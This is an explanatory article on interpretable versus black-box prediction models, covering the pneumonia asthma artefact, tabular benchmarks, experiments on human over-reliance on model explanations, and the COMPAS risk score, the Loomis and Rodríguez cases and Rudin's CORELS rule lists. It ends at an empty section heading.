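The 2015 model learned the asthma pattern again. It also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana later added heart disease to the list. The researchers suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, reach a doctor sooner and get more aggressive treatment.

Nobody had noticed this in the 1990s because the rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease. Caruana believes that the neural network had learned both patterns. The readable rules had revealed one dangerous pattern but not the others. Teams that build a simple model to find out what a complex one has learned should expect similar gaps.

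Other oddities came from how staff filled in the records. Heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of the patients, apparently because staff entered nothing when the pulse seemed normal, and there were no values between 40 and 120. If a clinic entered a patient's actual pulse of 75, the risk estimate would come from a part of the heart-rate curve that wasn't based on any data. A cardiologist who found both ends of the curve medically reasonable could still miss this.

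The age curve has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement around 65 may have changed people's insurance and activity, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. They are more confident about the jump at 67, where the error bars are fairly narrow. The jump at 86 could be an artefact, and a dip after age 100 probably is one, since very few patients were that old. A physician without statistical help could easily find a medical explanation for a bump that is only noise.

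### Why the curve is not enough

The asthma term shows that patients with asthma died less often. Caruana notes that people without a medical background can question that. Explaining it requires knowing how hospitals treat asthma, because the model's inputs described patients on arrival, not their later care. A statistician working alone could have confirmed that the pattern held for the test patients and kept it in the model.

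The doctors' explanation was itself a judgement. In Caruana's account, they say the pattern is "probably" true and that most of these patients were "probably" admitted immediately, but the 2015 paper states the explanation as fact.

Whether the pattern is a fault also depends on the model's purpose. An insurer estimating how much money to set aside should keep the asthma term, because people with asthma will presumably go on getting prompt treatment and surviving. A hospital should not keep the term in a model it uses to decide whether to give that treatment.

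A curve that physicians can read still shows an association, not a causal effect. To decide on admission, a physician needs to compare the patient's risk at home with her risk in hospital, but the records show only what happened under the care each patient got. Deleting or redrawing a curve does not provide that comparison. Caruana and colleagues agree that people should not read the curves causally, and they point out that a curve can change when the model is retrained with another input added or removed. They claim only that the curves let people raise questions that a black box would hide. Answering those questions takes further research, and it is usually unethical to withhold treatment from patients at random to get better data.

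The objection is a good reason not to treat an edited model as a guide to the effects of treatment. It is a weaker reason to give up the curves, since a black box trained on the same records has the same problem and readers can't see it there. But the asthma rule was easy to catch because it looked wrong to everyone who read it, and only controlled experiments can show how often readers catch less obvious faults.

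### Accuracy on the hospital data

The additive models were at least as accurate as the black boxes on the pneumonia data. Caruana and colleagues also tried them on a second task, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. They report these AUCs:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
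| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (black box) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost, boosted trees (black box) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The table doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana says that the additive model matched the best neural networks from the 1990s. Much of its lead over logistic regression on pneumonia seems to come from the flexible shape of its curves. Its score fell by about 0.01 when the researchers replaced exact values with the experts' age bands and similar ranges.

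The readmission model is readable only in a limited sense. It has 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to inspect. The researchers instead sort the terms by how much each adds to a particular patient's risk. For one patient with a 93% risk of readmission, the top four terms were all counts of earlier hospital stays. A doctor can check a single prediction this way, but a bad term that affects only a few unusual patients may never be noticed.

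### Accuracy across many data sets

Two hospital data sets are too few to show whether interpretable models are generally less accurate, as Rystrøm and colleagues think they must be. Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp and her co-authors compared simple models, such as short rule lists and small decision trees, with black boxes on nearly 100 data sets. INSEAD Knowledge's summary of the study, *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, reports that a simple model could replace the black box without any loss of accuracy on almost 70% of them. It adds that black boxes may be the only feasible option for images, audio and video.

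In their heart attack study, Bin Tareaf and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy from using interpretable models. They trained ten types of model on survey answers from 442,067 people. The best model reached an AUC of 0.8440, compared with 0.8430 for the explainable boosting machine and 0.8405 for logistic regression. Given 1,000 pairs of people, each with one person who had had a heart attack and one who had not, the best model would rank about one more pair correctly than the explainable boosting machine.

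The choice of inputs mattered far more. Earlier studies of this survey had reported AUCs of around 0.89, but they included questions about diagnosed heart disease and chest scans, which often follow a heart attack and so reveal the outcome being predicted. Without those two questions, every model's AUC fell by about 0.05.

The benchmark *TabArena* (2025) is less favourable to interpretable models. It compares methods on 51 data sets that come as ordinary tables, and its maintainers keep adding new entries. It ranks them by Elo, a rating borrowed from chess. A lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss, as Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains. Another measure, improvability, is the share of a method's error that you could avoid by switching to the best method for each data set. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give the standings at the end of October 2026:

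| Method | Rank out of 99 | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1 | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 27 | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 58 | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | 74 | 1,173 | 22.7% |
| Linear models | 94 | 988 | 33.8% |

All but the first are the versions that did best after tuning and combining several models into one. A single tuned explainable boosting machine, which is easier to read, has an Elo of 1,220. The ranks overstate the number of competing methods, because many appear two or three times with different settings.

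By these ratings, the explainable boosting machine would lose to CatBoost on about 70% of data sets and to Kumo-Tabular on about 98%. But Elo counts only wins, not their margins, so a model that is slightly better on every data set gets a huge lead.

Improvability is a better measure of the size of the gap. For yes-or-no predictions, the error is 1 minus the AUC. The percentages in the table imply that CatBoost has roughly 5% less error than the explainable boosting machine, and Kumo-Tabular roughly 17% less. If the explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.85 on a data set, CatBoost would have about 0.857 and Kumo-Tabular about 0.875.

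This conversion is rough, because the percentages are averages over very different data sets, 13 of which involve predicting an amount instead of a yes or no. The percentages can also make a tiny improvement look large. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) points to two data sets on which the AUC is already above 0.997. Going from 0.997 to 0.998 removes a third of the error, but hardly anyone would notice the difference in practice.

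Even so, a gap of 0.025 could matter to a hospital with thousands of patients, and the gap has grown quickly. CatBoost's improvability was 7.6% in the original 2025 standings and is now more than twice that, mainly because the best methods have improved so much. Random forests, however, are black boxes and still rank below the explainable boosting machine, so choosing a black box does not guarantee higher accuracy.

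The heart attack study does not contradict the benchmark. It used foundation models from 2025, which were weaker than today's, and answers to a telephone survey may contain little information beyond what a simple model can extract. A team therefore needs to measure the gap between simple models and foundation models on its own data.

A model that learns that asthma protects against pneumonia gets a higher AUC as a result, because the test patients come from the same hospitals as the training patients. Some of a black box's lead in AUC may therefore come from patterns that a physician would want to remove.

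### Reading a tabular foundation model

The top-ranked methods on the benchmark are tabular foundation models, large neural networks that a developer trains once, usually on huge numbers of artificial tables. A hospital then gives the network a table of past patients and their outcomes, along with a new patient's data, and it predicts the new patient's outcome without further training. In November, *Seldon TFM family* (2026) already listed a new leader, LimiX-2-1016, among 109 entries.

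These models are black boxes because they are complex, and some are also secret. Prior Labs, a German company, lets anyone download its basic model but deliberately does not describe how its most accurate version works.

Researchers have only begun to look inside Prior Labs' models. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) gave an older model tables generated from simple formulas, such as z = a·b + c. They could recover the intermediate product a·b from the network's middle layers, which suggests that the model works through the formula in steps. But across many separate tables, it seemed to encode a formula's coefficients differently each time. An examiner would therefore have to start again with each new data set, and would have no known formula to look for in real patient data.

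*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) replaces the last step of a tabular foundation model so that every prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. The modified model was about as accurate as existing foundation models on 55 data sets. A physician could see which earlier patients counted most towards a prediction, but not why the network treated them as similar. For a patient with asthma, these might be mostly other people with asthma who had survived, and the physician would still have to know that they had been in intensive care.

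## Experiments on whether people catch a model's mistakes

Researchers can test whether people catch a model's mistakes by choosing cases where they know the model is wrong. They show some participants how the model reached its output and others only the output, then compare the two groups' answers. A good explanation should lead people to accept the model's correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. If it only makes people agree with the model more often, it increases over-reliance, which means accepting wrong outputs.

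### Apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four such experiments with an interpretable model. They paid 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to estimate apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood. Most had help from a linear regression, which works like a logistic regression but predicts an amount instead of a probability.

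Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its prediction. The model used either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and hiding the weights did not change the predictions, so any difference between those who saw the weights and those who did not came from how the model was presented.

The model had a fault that anyone could find in its weights. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 above the same apartment with one bathroom. The researchers put a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment at the end of the test.

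In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict. On ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than other people followed the eight-input black box. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not. The later experiments looked for the reason:

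| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers changed | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical American levels | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People no longer guessed the model's prediction first | Worse |
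| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual mix of rooms | No significant difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. People who knew the weights could guess the inflated prediction accurately and may then have stuck to their guess. But the effect appeared again in the fourth experiment, where nobody made such a guess, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers think the weights also gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. The warning's benefit fits that explanation, although the warning helped by telling people where to look. A designer can add such warnings only for oddities that another check has already detected.

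### Data scientists and their charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied 11 data scientists, who examine models for a living, at a large technology company. They gave each one a data set on American incomes, a trained model and a tool for examining it. Six had an additive model of the kind that Caruana's team used for pneumonia. The other five had a black-box model made of boosted trees, along with SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs.

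The researchers had tampered with the data. For instance, for a tenth of the people who earned more than $50,000, they had replaced the real age with the average, 38, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. They asked each participant about the relationship between age and income, and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as success. Four of the 11 noticed the jump, and only one noticed that the data listed federal employees under three different names.

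On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One of them saw the jump at 38 and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with labels rearranged to make the least important inputs look the most important. Users of the additive model read their charts more accurately and with less effort than SHAP users. When the labels were wrong, they were also less confident in the model than SHAP users were. But few people in any group said they suspected a problem with the data or the model, and about two-thirds of all participants considered the model ready for use.

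Caruana, a coauthor, works for Microsoft, which supplies the additive-model software, so someone else needs to repeat the comparison between the two tools. That connection gave no incentive to report how much the software's users missed.

### Clinicians and heat maps

In a randomised study published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested people who knew the subject matter. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two patients alone and six with a model's predictions. The researchers had deliberately biased the models used for three of those six. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map highlighting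 the areas of the X-ray that counted most towards the prediction.

One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. According to Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as the patients' low bone density.

Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The sound model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The roughly 2-point difference that heat maps made with the biased models could easily be due to chance, as its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The study therefore does not rule out that heat maps reverse more than half of the loss in accuracy.

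A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output but not how the model used them. A clinician who sees a highlighted rib cannot tell whether the model responded to the bone or to the lung behind it. To recognise the fault, the clinician would have to suspect that the model was estimating the patient's age.

Other research on medical images has found similar results. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but the further gain was not statistically significant. The reviewers rated only eight of the studies they assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. There is stronger evidence that wrong advice does harm. *Inequity in imaging*, by a subcommittee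 of the European Society of Radiology, cites studies in which faulty AI led radiologists to wrong decisions on mammograms, lung nodules and chest X-rays.

### Radiologists in three departments

Clinicians at work can ignore a model's output, unlike those in an experiment, who have to deal with it. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The researchers observed them for more than 500 hours over ten months, recorded over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. Each department used a neural network that gave no reasons for its results, and the radiologists looked at a result only after forming their own opinion. In all three departments, the result differed from the radiologist's opinion in most cases.

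Only the chest radiologists, who look for lung cancer, regularly changed their minds. When the tool circled a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, adjusted the contrast and compared earlier scans. They also scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the CT scan to tell a nodule, which ends abruptly, from a blood vessel, which continues from slice to slice. One radiologist checked three circles this way, rejected one and added the other two to his findings.

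The breast radiologists each read images of more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes per patient. Their tool marked many harmless calcium deposits, and they usually dismissed its marks after a glance. They found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was malignant than to find it, and a mark without a reason did little to help them decide.

The children's radiologists estimated bone age, a measure of how far a child's skeleton has developed, by comparing an X-ray of the hand with textbook images one year apart. Their tool gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", and they could not work out how it got such precise figures. They could check its answer only against the X-ray and textbook they had already used, so they looked again and usually kept their first answer.

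Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference. The lung tool helped with something the chest radiologists were unsure about, they had more time than their colleagues in breast imaging, and CT scans gave them more evidence. The chest radiologists never learned how the network worked. They checked its claims against the scan, which people can do with both black-box and interpretable models. Radiologists can catch individual errors this way, but they could easily miss a pattern, such as a tool overlooking nodules more often in one group of patients.

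The researchers could not follow the patients long enough to find out who had been right. The chest radiologists used the tool's advice most, but nobody knows whether this made their diagnoses more accurate.

### Language models that explain their answers

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary prose, which a doctor or a lawyer can read without knowing any statistics. But the prose might not describe how the model reached its answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) points out that users of the leading models see only a summary of the reasoning. In one part of the paper's experiment, DeepSeek V3 wrote explanations for answers that another model, R1, had produced.

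*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) lists several earlier studies, from 2021 to 2025, in which explanations made people agree with an AI system more often, whether or not it was right. Other researchers tried to make users more cautious, which reduced over-reliance but didn't make users better at telling when to rely on the system.

An experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, had a better result. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports these figures:

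| Help that participants received | Agreed with correct AI answers | Avoided wrong AI answers and got it right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Unlike the heat maps and the apartment model's weights, the language model's explanations improved both figures. The percentages also imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so participants in the other three groups would have scored higher by copying every answer. For every 100 questions, the AI got 40 wrong. People who saw a language model's explanation corrected 19 of those 40, still fewer than half, while people who saw only the answer corrected 11.

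Part of the reason may be that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the answer. A participant can compare each step of the argument with the text. A clinician looking at an X-ray usually needs knowledge that the image does not contain.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer models have long since surpassed. The advice was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

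The radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group and 7.2 points higher than those who received only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

Their figures on wrong advice do not support that conclusion very well. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists given step-by-step reasoning accepted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time, and those given little or no explanation accepted it 30.6% of the time. Some of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for this difference, but it was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at cases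 in which all three kinds of advice were equally right or equally wrong.

The list of five diagnoses had the worst effect, although physicians often make such lists themselves. When the first diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists accepted that diagnosis 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of other possibilities.

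The new studies therefore only partly overturn the older results. Written reasoning can help people catch errors they can check from the text, but it was no better than a bare diagnosis at keeping the radiologists from accepting a wrong one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) still calls the findings on explanations and reliance conflicting. It tests explanations of why the model is uncertain, alongside the usual explanations of why it reached its verdict.

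These experiments will become harder to run as models improve. If a model is nearly always right, people who trust all its output do well, so every type of explanation appears to work. Researchers then need many more cases, or deliberately chosen errors, to find out whether people are still checking.

Whether people form their own judgement before seeing a model's prediction also matters. The apartment experiment in which they did so suggests that an early judgement protects them from a clear model's errors. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research suggesting that diagnostic advice helps most before a physician has formed a hypothesis and hardly at all afterwards. A hospital that requires physicians to commit to a diagnosis before seeing advice may therefore reduce over-reliance but lose some of the benefit of good advice.

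### Loss of skill among experts

The chest radiologists could check their tool because they knew how to read a scan without it. If experts lose that skill by relying on a tool, they also become worse at noticing its mistakes.

The hospital study has one small example of dependence on AI. When the lung tool's results failed to load, a radiologist became flustered, went through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote her report without them. She said the tool occasionally found something real that she had missed. Her reaction shows that she valued the tool's help, but not that she had become worse at reading scans herself.

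Stronger evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for detecting polyps. In examinations performed without the tool, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% before the tool's introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in workload or patients may explain some of the drop. Still, a doctor who finds fewer growths unaided is also less likely to notice one that the tool has missed.

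Supporters of transparent models hope for the opposite effect. *Critical Engagement* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that practitioners can improve their judgement if they understand how a model reached its recommendation and examine it critically. A pilot for the apartment study suggests that people learn from clear models. Participants who had seen the weights of the two-input model made first estimates closer to its predictions, even before they saw its prediction for that apartment. The researchers suspected that these people had learned the weights, which included $350,000 for every bathroom.

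Another proposal, from the physician Eric Topol and the Harvard AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar, is to give AI and radiologists clearly separate roles. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Rajpurkar describes the field as "stuck between distrust and dependence". With separate roles, radiologists wouldn't have to second-guess every result, but they would get less practice at the tasks the AI took over, and someone would still have to check the AI's work.

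### Examining a whole model before deployment

Those who favour interpretable models can reply that most of these experiments tested the wrong task. They asked people to judge a single output, such as the price of one apartment or the diagnosis of one patient. The pneumonia researchers found the asthma rule by examining a whole model before any hospital used it, with doctors available to explain what they saw.

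The apartment study itself supports this reply. The researchers needed apartments that the model would price wrongly, so they read its weights, saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and built the test around that. They write that such analysis would have been harder with a black box. Participants who saw the same weights did not use them this way, but they were not looking for a fault in the model, and most presumably had no training in regression.

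The data scientists' results are harder for supporters to explain. They examined a whole model, they knew about machine learning, and a question directed them to the relationship between age and income, but seven of the 11 still missed the jump at 38. Supporters can object that most of the participants did not know the data set. On average, they rated their familiarity with it at 2 out of 7, and they could not ask anyone who had compiled it. Someone who worked with the data daily might have recognised 38 as the average age and guessed that it stood in for missing values.

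In the survey, users of the additive model read the charts better and were more sceptical of false ones than users of a black box with SHAP. But participants in both groups were willing to deploy the model, so a readable chart is of limited use if reviewers do not investigate what looks odd.

A fairer test would give teams of domain experts and data scientists several days to examine either an interpretable model or a black box, each with the same planted faults, and count how many they found. Sanchez and Yu want researchers to test interpretation methods on dozens of tasks, including artificial ones with known answers, because developers often try a method on only a handful of examples. An organisation could run a small version of the planted-fault test on its own reviewers. Before they examine a new model, a colleague could put a fault like the false ages into a copy of the training data,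 retrain the model on that copy and see whether any reviewer asks about the fault.

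## The COMPAS risk score and its simple rivals

Many defendants in American courts cannot examine the risk scores that judges see about them, because the supplier keeps the formula secret. The best-known example is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, now called equivant, designed it to help prison and probation services supervise and treat offenders. Judges and parole boards later began using it too.

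### How COMPAS produces a score

Staff use the person's criminal file and an interview to fill in a questionnaire of up to 137 items. The items cover both facts, such as the number of earlier arrests, and opinions, such as how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage. The program turns some of the answers into subscales, such as history of violence, and combines these with the person's current age and age at first arrest. It then compares the total with a reference group and converts it to a score from 1 to 10. According to Stanford Rewired's *Data and Discretion*, scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

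Most of the 137 items on the COMPAS questionnaire serve a separate assessment of needs such as housing and treatment, though critics often give 137 as the number of inputs to the risk score. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant puts the number of risk inputs at six. Outside researchers counted up to 26 questionnaire items used in the score for violent crime. The two figures may be compatible if equivant counts each subscale as one input.

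Northpointe says that every agency using COMPAS can see all the variables and how the program scores them. Defendants see their scores and some of the recorded answers, but not the weights.

### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales, which cover misconduct before trial, any new crime and violent crime. The report containing the scores included a warning that they were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The judge nevertheless cited the risk assessment as one of his reasons for ruling out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement and five years of supervision.

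Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. He said that he could not check the score's accuracy because the formula was secret, that the score judged him as a member of a group, and that it took his sex into account. Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected all three claims. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Bradley (2016) wrote for the court that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers printed in his report and dispute the result. The sentencing judge had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

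The court's reply does not really answer the complaint about secrecy. Loomis could confirm that the report listed 12 earlier arrests, but he could not find out how much they had raised his score. He believed the program counted sex as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with men and women with women. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that the judges had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. She called it a mistake for her colleagues to refuse a brief from Northpointe, because the court "needed all the help it could get."

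Under the ruling, judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also cannot be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision, and judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report that contains a score must carry five warnings:

- The supplier has kept secret how the program weighs its factors and calculates scores.
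- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether the scores class too many minority offenders as high risk.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring.
- The developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

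These rules are hard to apply together. A judge may not use the score to decide on prison, but may use it to identify low-risk offenders who would otherwise go to prison and could be spared it. A defendant with a high score loses that chance. According to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to do so themselves without knowing how much weight anything else carries in the score. The warnings omit this fact, which a judge would need, and include no guidance on how far to discount a score.

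### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State, compared his score with other prisoners' results and learned more about it than Loomis did about his. The lawyer Rebecca Wexler tells his story in Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017). Rodríguez had been in prison for 26 years, since he was 16, and had not broken a prison rule in the last ten. In July 2016 the parole board denied him parole, partly because COMPAS gave him a high score for prison misconduct.

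Rodríguez found that the evaluator had wrongly ticked yes on question 19 of his questionnaire, which asks whether the person appears to have "notable disciplinary issues". To find out whether this mattered, Rodríguez looked at the results of prisoners with similar backgrounds. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. When staff reassessed another man and changed only that answer from yes to no, that man's score fell from 8 to 1.

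Wexler wrote in *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (The New York Times, 2017) that Rodríguez could not explain the error's effect without knowing the weights. Her longer account shows that he had good evidence of that effect from other prisoners, though he could not calculate what his own score should have been.

A staff member agreed in writing that the answer should change, but nobody corrected the score. Rodríguez went back to the board in January 2017 with the same high score, and this time he won parole. A published formula would have spared him the work of figuring out how the score was calculated. But he also needed somebody with a duty to reassess him, because he did not get a new assessment even after convincing the staff member.

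### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rodríguez's case is part of the evidence in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), the best-known argument against using black boxes where people's health or liberty is at stake.

Rudin first argues that any post-hoc explanation of a model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that reproduced everything the model computes would make the model unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the user does not know which. Even an explanation that always predicts the model's output may rely on different inputs. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in American crime data, so the explanation for a predicted arrest might be "because they are black" even when the model does not use race.

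She also argues that complicated questionnaires make mistakes harder to notice. She estimates that if staff enter 1% of answers wrongly, more than half of questionnaires with over 130 items contain an error. Assuming independent errors, the share for 130 items is 1 − 0.99^130, or 73%. But an error changes the score only if the score uses that answer. The share with an error in a relevant answer is 23% for the 26 items behind the violence score and 3% for a model that uses only age, sex and prior offences, although a mistake in one of three inputs is likely to distort the score more.

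Rudin also argues that a black box is rarely necessary, because many different models fitted to a limited set of records usually predict about equally well. Statisticians call these models the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If the set is large, it probably includes a model that people can read. This is expected rather than proven, and the tabular benchmarks now show a real gap between readable and black-box models for some kinds of data. For predicting rearrest, the evidence supports her. Abrahamson's opinion cites a study in which a model with four inputs (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) did as well as COMPAS.

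Equally accurate models can treat individuals very differently. Suppose two models are each right about 65 of 100 defendants. They might both be right about only 30, while each alone is right about another 35. They would then disagree about 70 people, and whoever chooses between them could not do so based on accuracy. If the model is secret, the defendants cannot see what was chosen or argue for a different one.

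Rudin suggests that the law could forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require suppliers to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

### How CORELS finds a rule list

Rudin's main example of an alternative to COMPAS comes from CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), a method that she and her colleagues developed. It searches for a short list of if-then rules that a person applies in order, stopping at the first one that fits. The method looks for the list with the lowest cost:

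cost = share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

The constant λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, another rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth adding.

There are too many possible lists to try each one, so CORELS uses a technique called branch and bound to rule out large groups at once. Suppose the penalty per rule, λ, is 0.01, and the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33% of people. Its score is 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36, where lower is better. CORELS then reaches lists that begin with two other rules, which together misclassify 35% of all the people in the data. Later rules can't correct those errors because they apply only to people the first two did not cover. Every list that begins this way therefore scores at least 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.37, so CORELS can discard them all without checking each one. Once it has checked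 or discarded every possible list, it has proved that none scores lower than the best one it found.

The proof applies only to the records, the penalty and the menu of possible conditions that the researchers supplied. It doesn't show that the list will be the best for next year's defendants, or that it is fair. For records from Broward County, Florida, CORELS finished in under a minute and produced this list for predicting arrest within two years:

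1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Daniel and Robert are invented defendants. Daniel is 20 and has no prior offences. The first rule fits him, so the list predicts an arrest. Robert is 24 and has three prior offences. He is too old for the first two rules and has one offence too few for the third, so the list predicts no arrest.

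A lawyer can attack these results without using statistics. Daniel has a clean record and Robert does not. The list would predict no arrest if Daniel were a woman, and an arrest if Robert were a year younger. Rudin and her co-authors do not recommend using the list, but they write in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) that its advantage is that people can criticise it. That paper prints the list with slightly different age bands, 19–20 and 21–22, a discrepancy any reader can spot.

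### Accuracy of COMPAS, the rule list and lay people

On the Broward County data, Rudin reports, the CORELS list and COMPAS have similar rates of both correct and mistaken predictions.

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College made a broader comparison in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). They recruited 400 people online. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants from the same county, which included sex, age and criminal history but not race, and predicted whether each defendant would be arrested again within two years.

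| Who or what made the prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| One lay person, on average | 62.1% |
| Majority vote of 20 lay people | 67.0% |
| COMPAS, for the same 1,000 defendants | 65.2% |
| Logistic regression on age and number of previous convictions | 66.8% |

Dressel and Farid tested the regression on the full set of about 7,000 defendants, for whom COMPAS was right 65.4% of the time.

In its reply, equivant objected, fairly, that Dressel and Farid had described COMPAS as having 137 inputs. It also said they had probably tested the two-input model on the data used to train it. In fact, they had held back a fifth of the records for testing, but these came from the same county, so the study doesn't show how the model would do elsewhere. The company also welcomed the equal accuracy because it confirmed that COMPAS reaches an AUC of about 0.70, a common standard for such tools. That is a reasonable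 defence of the score's validity, but it gives a court no reason to prefer a secret formula to a public one that does as well.

### What outsiders learned without the formula

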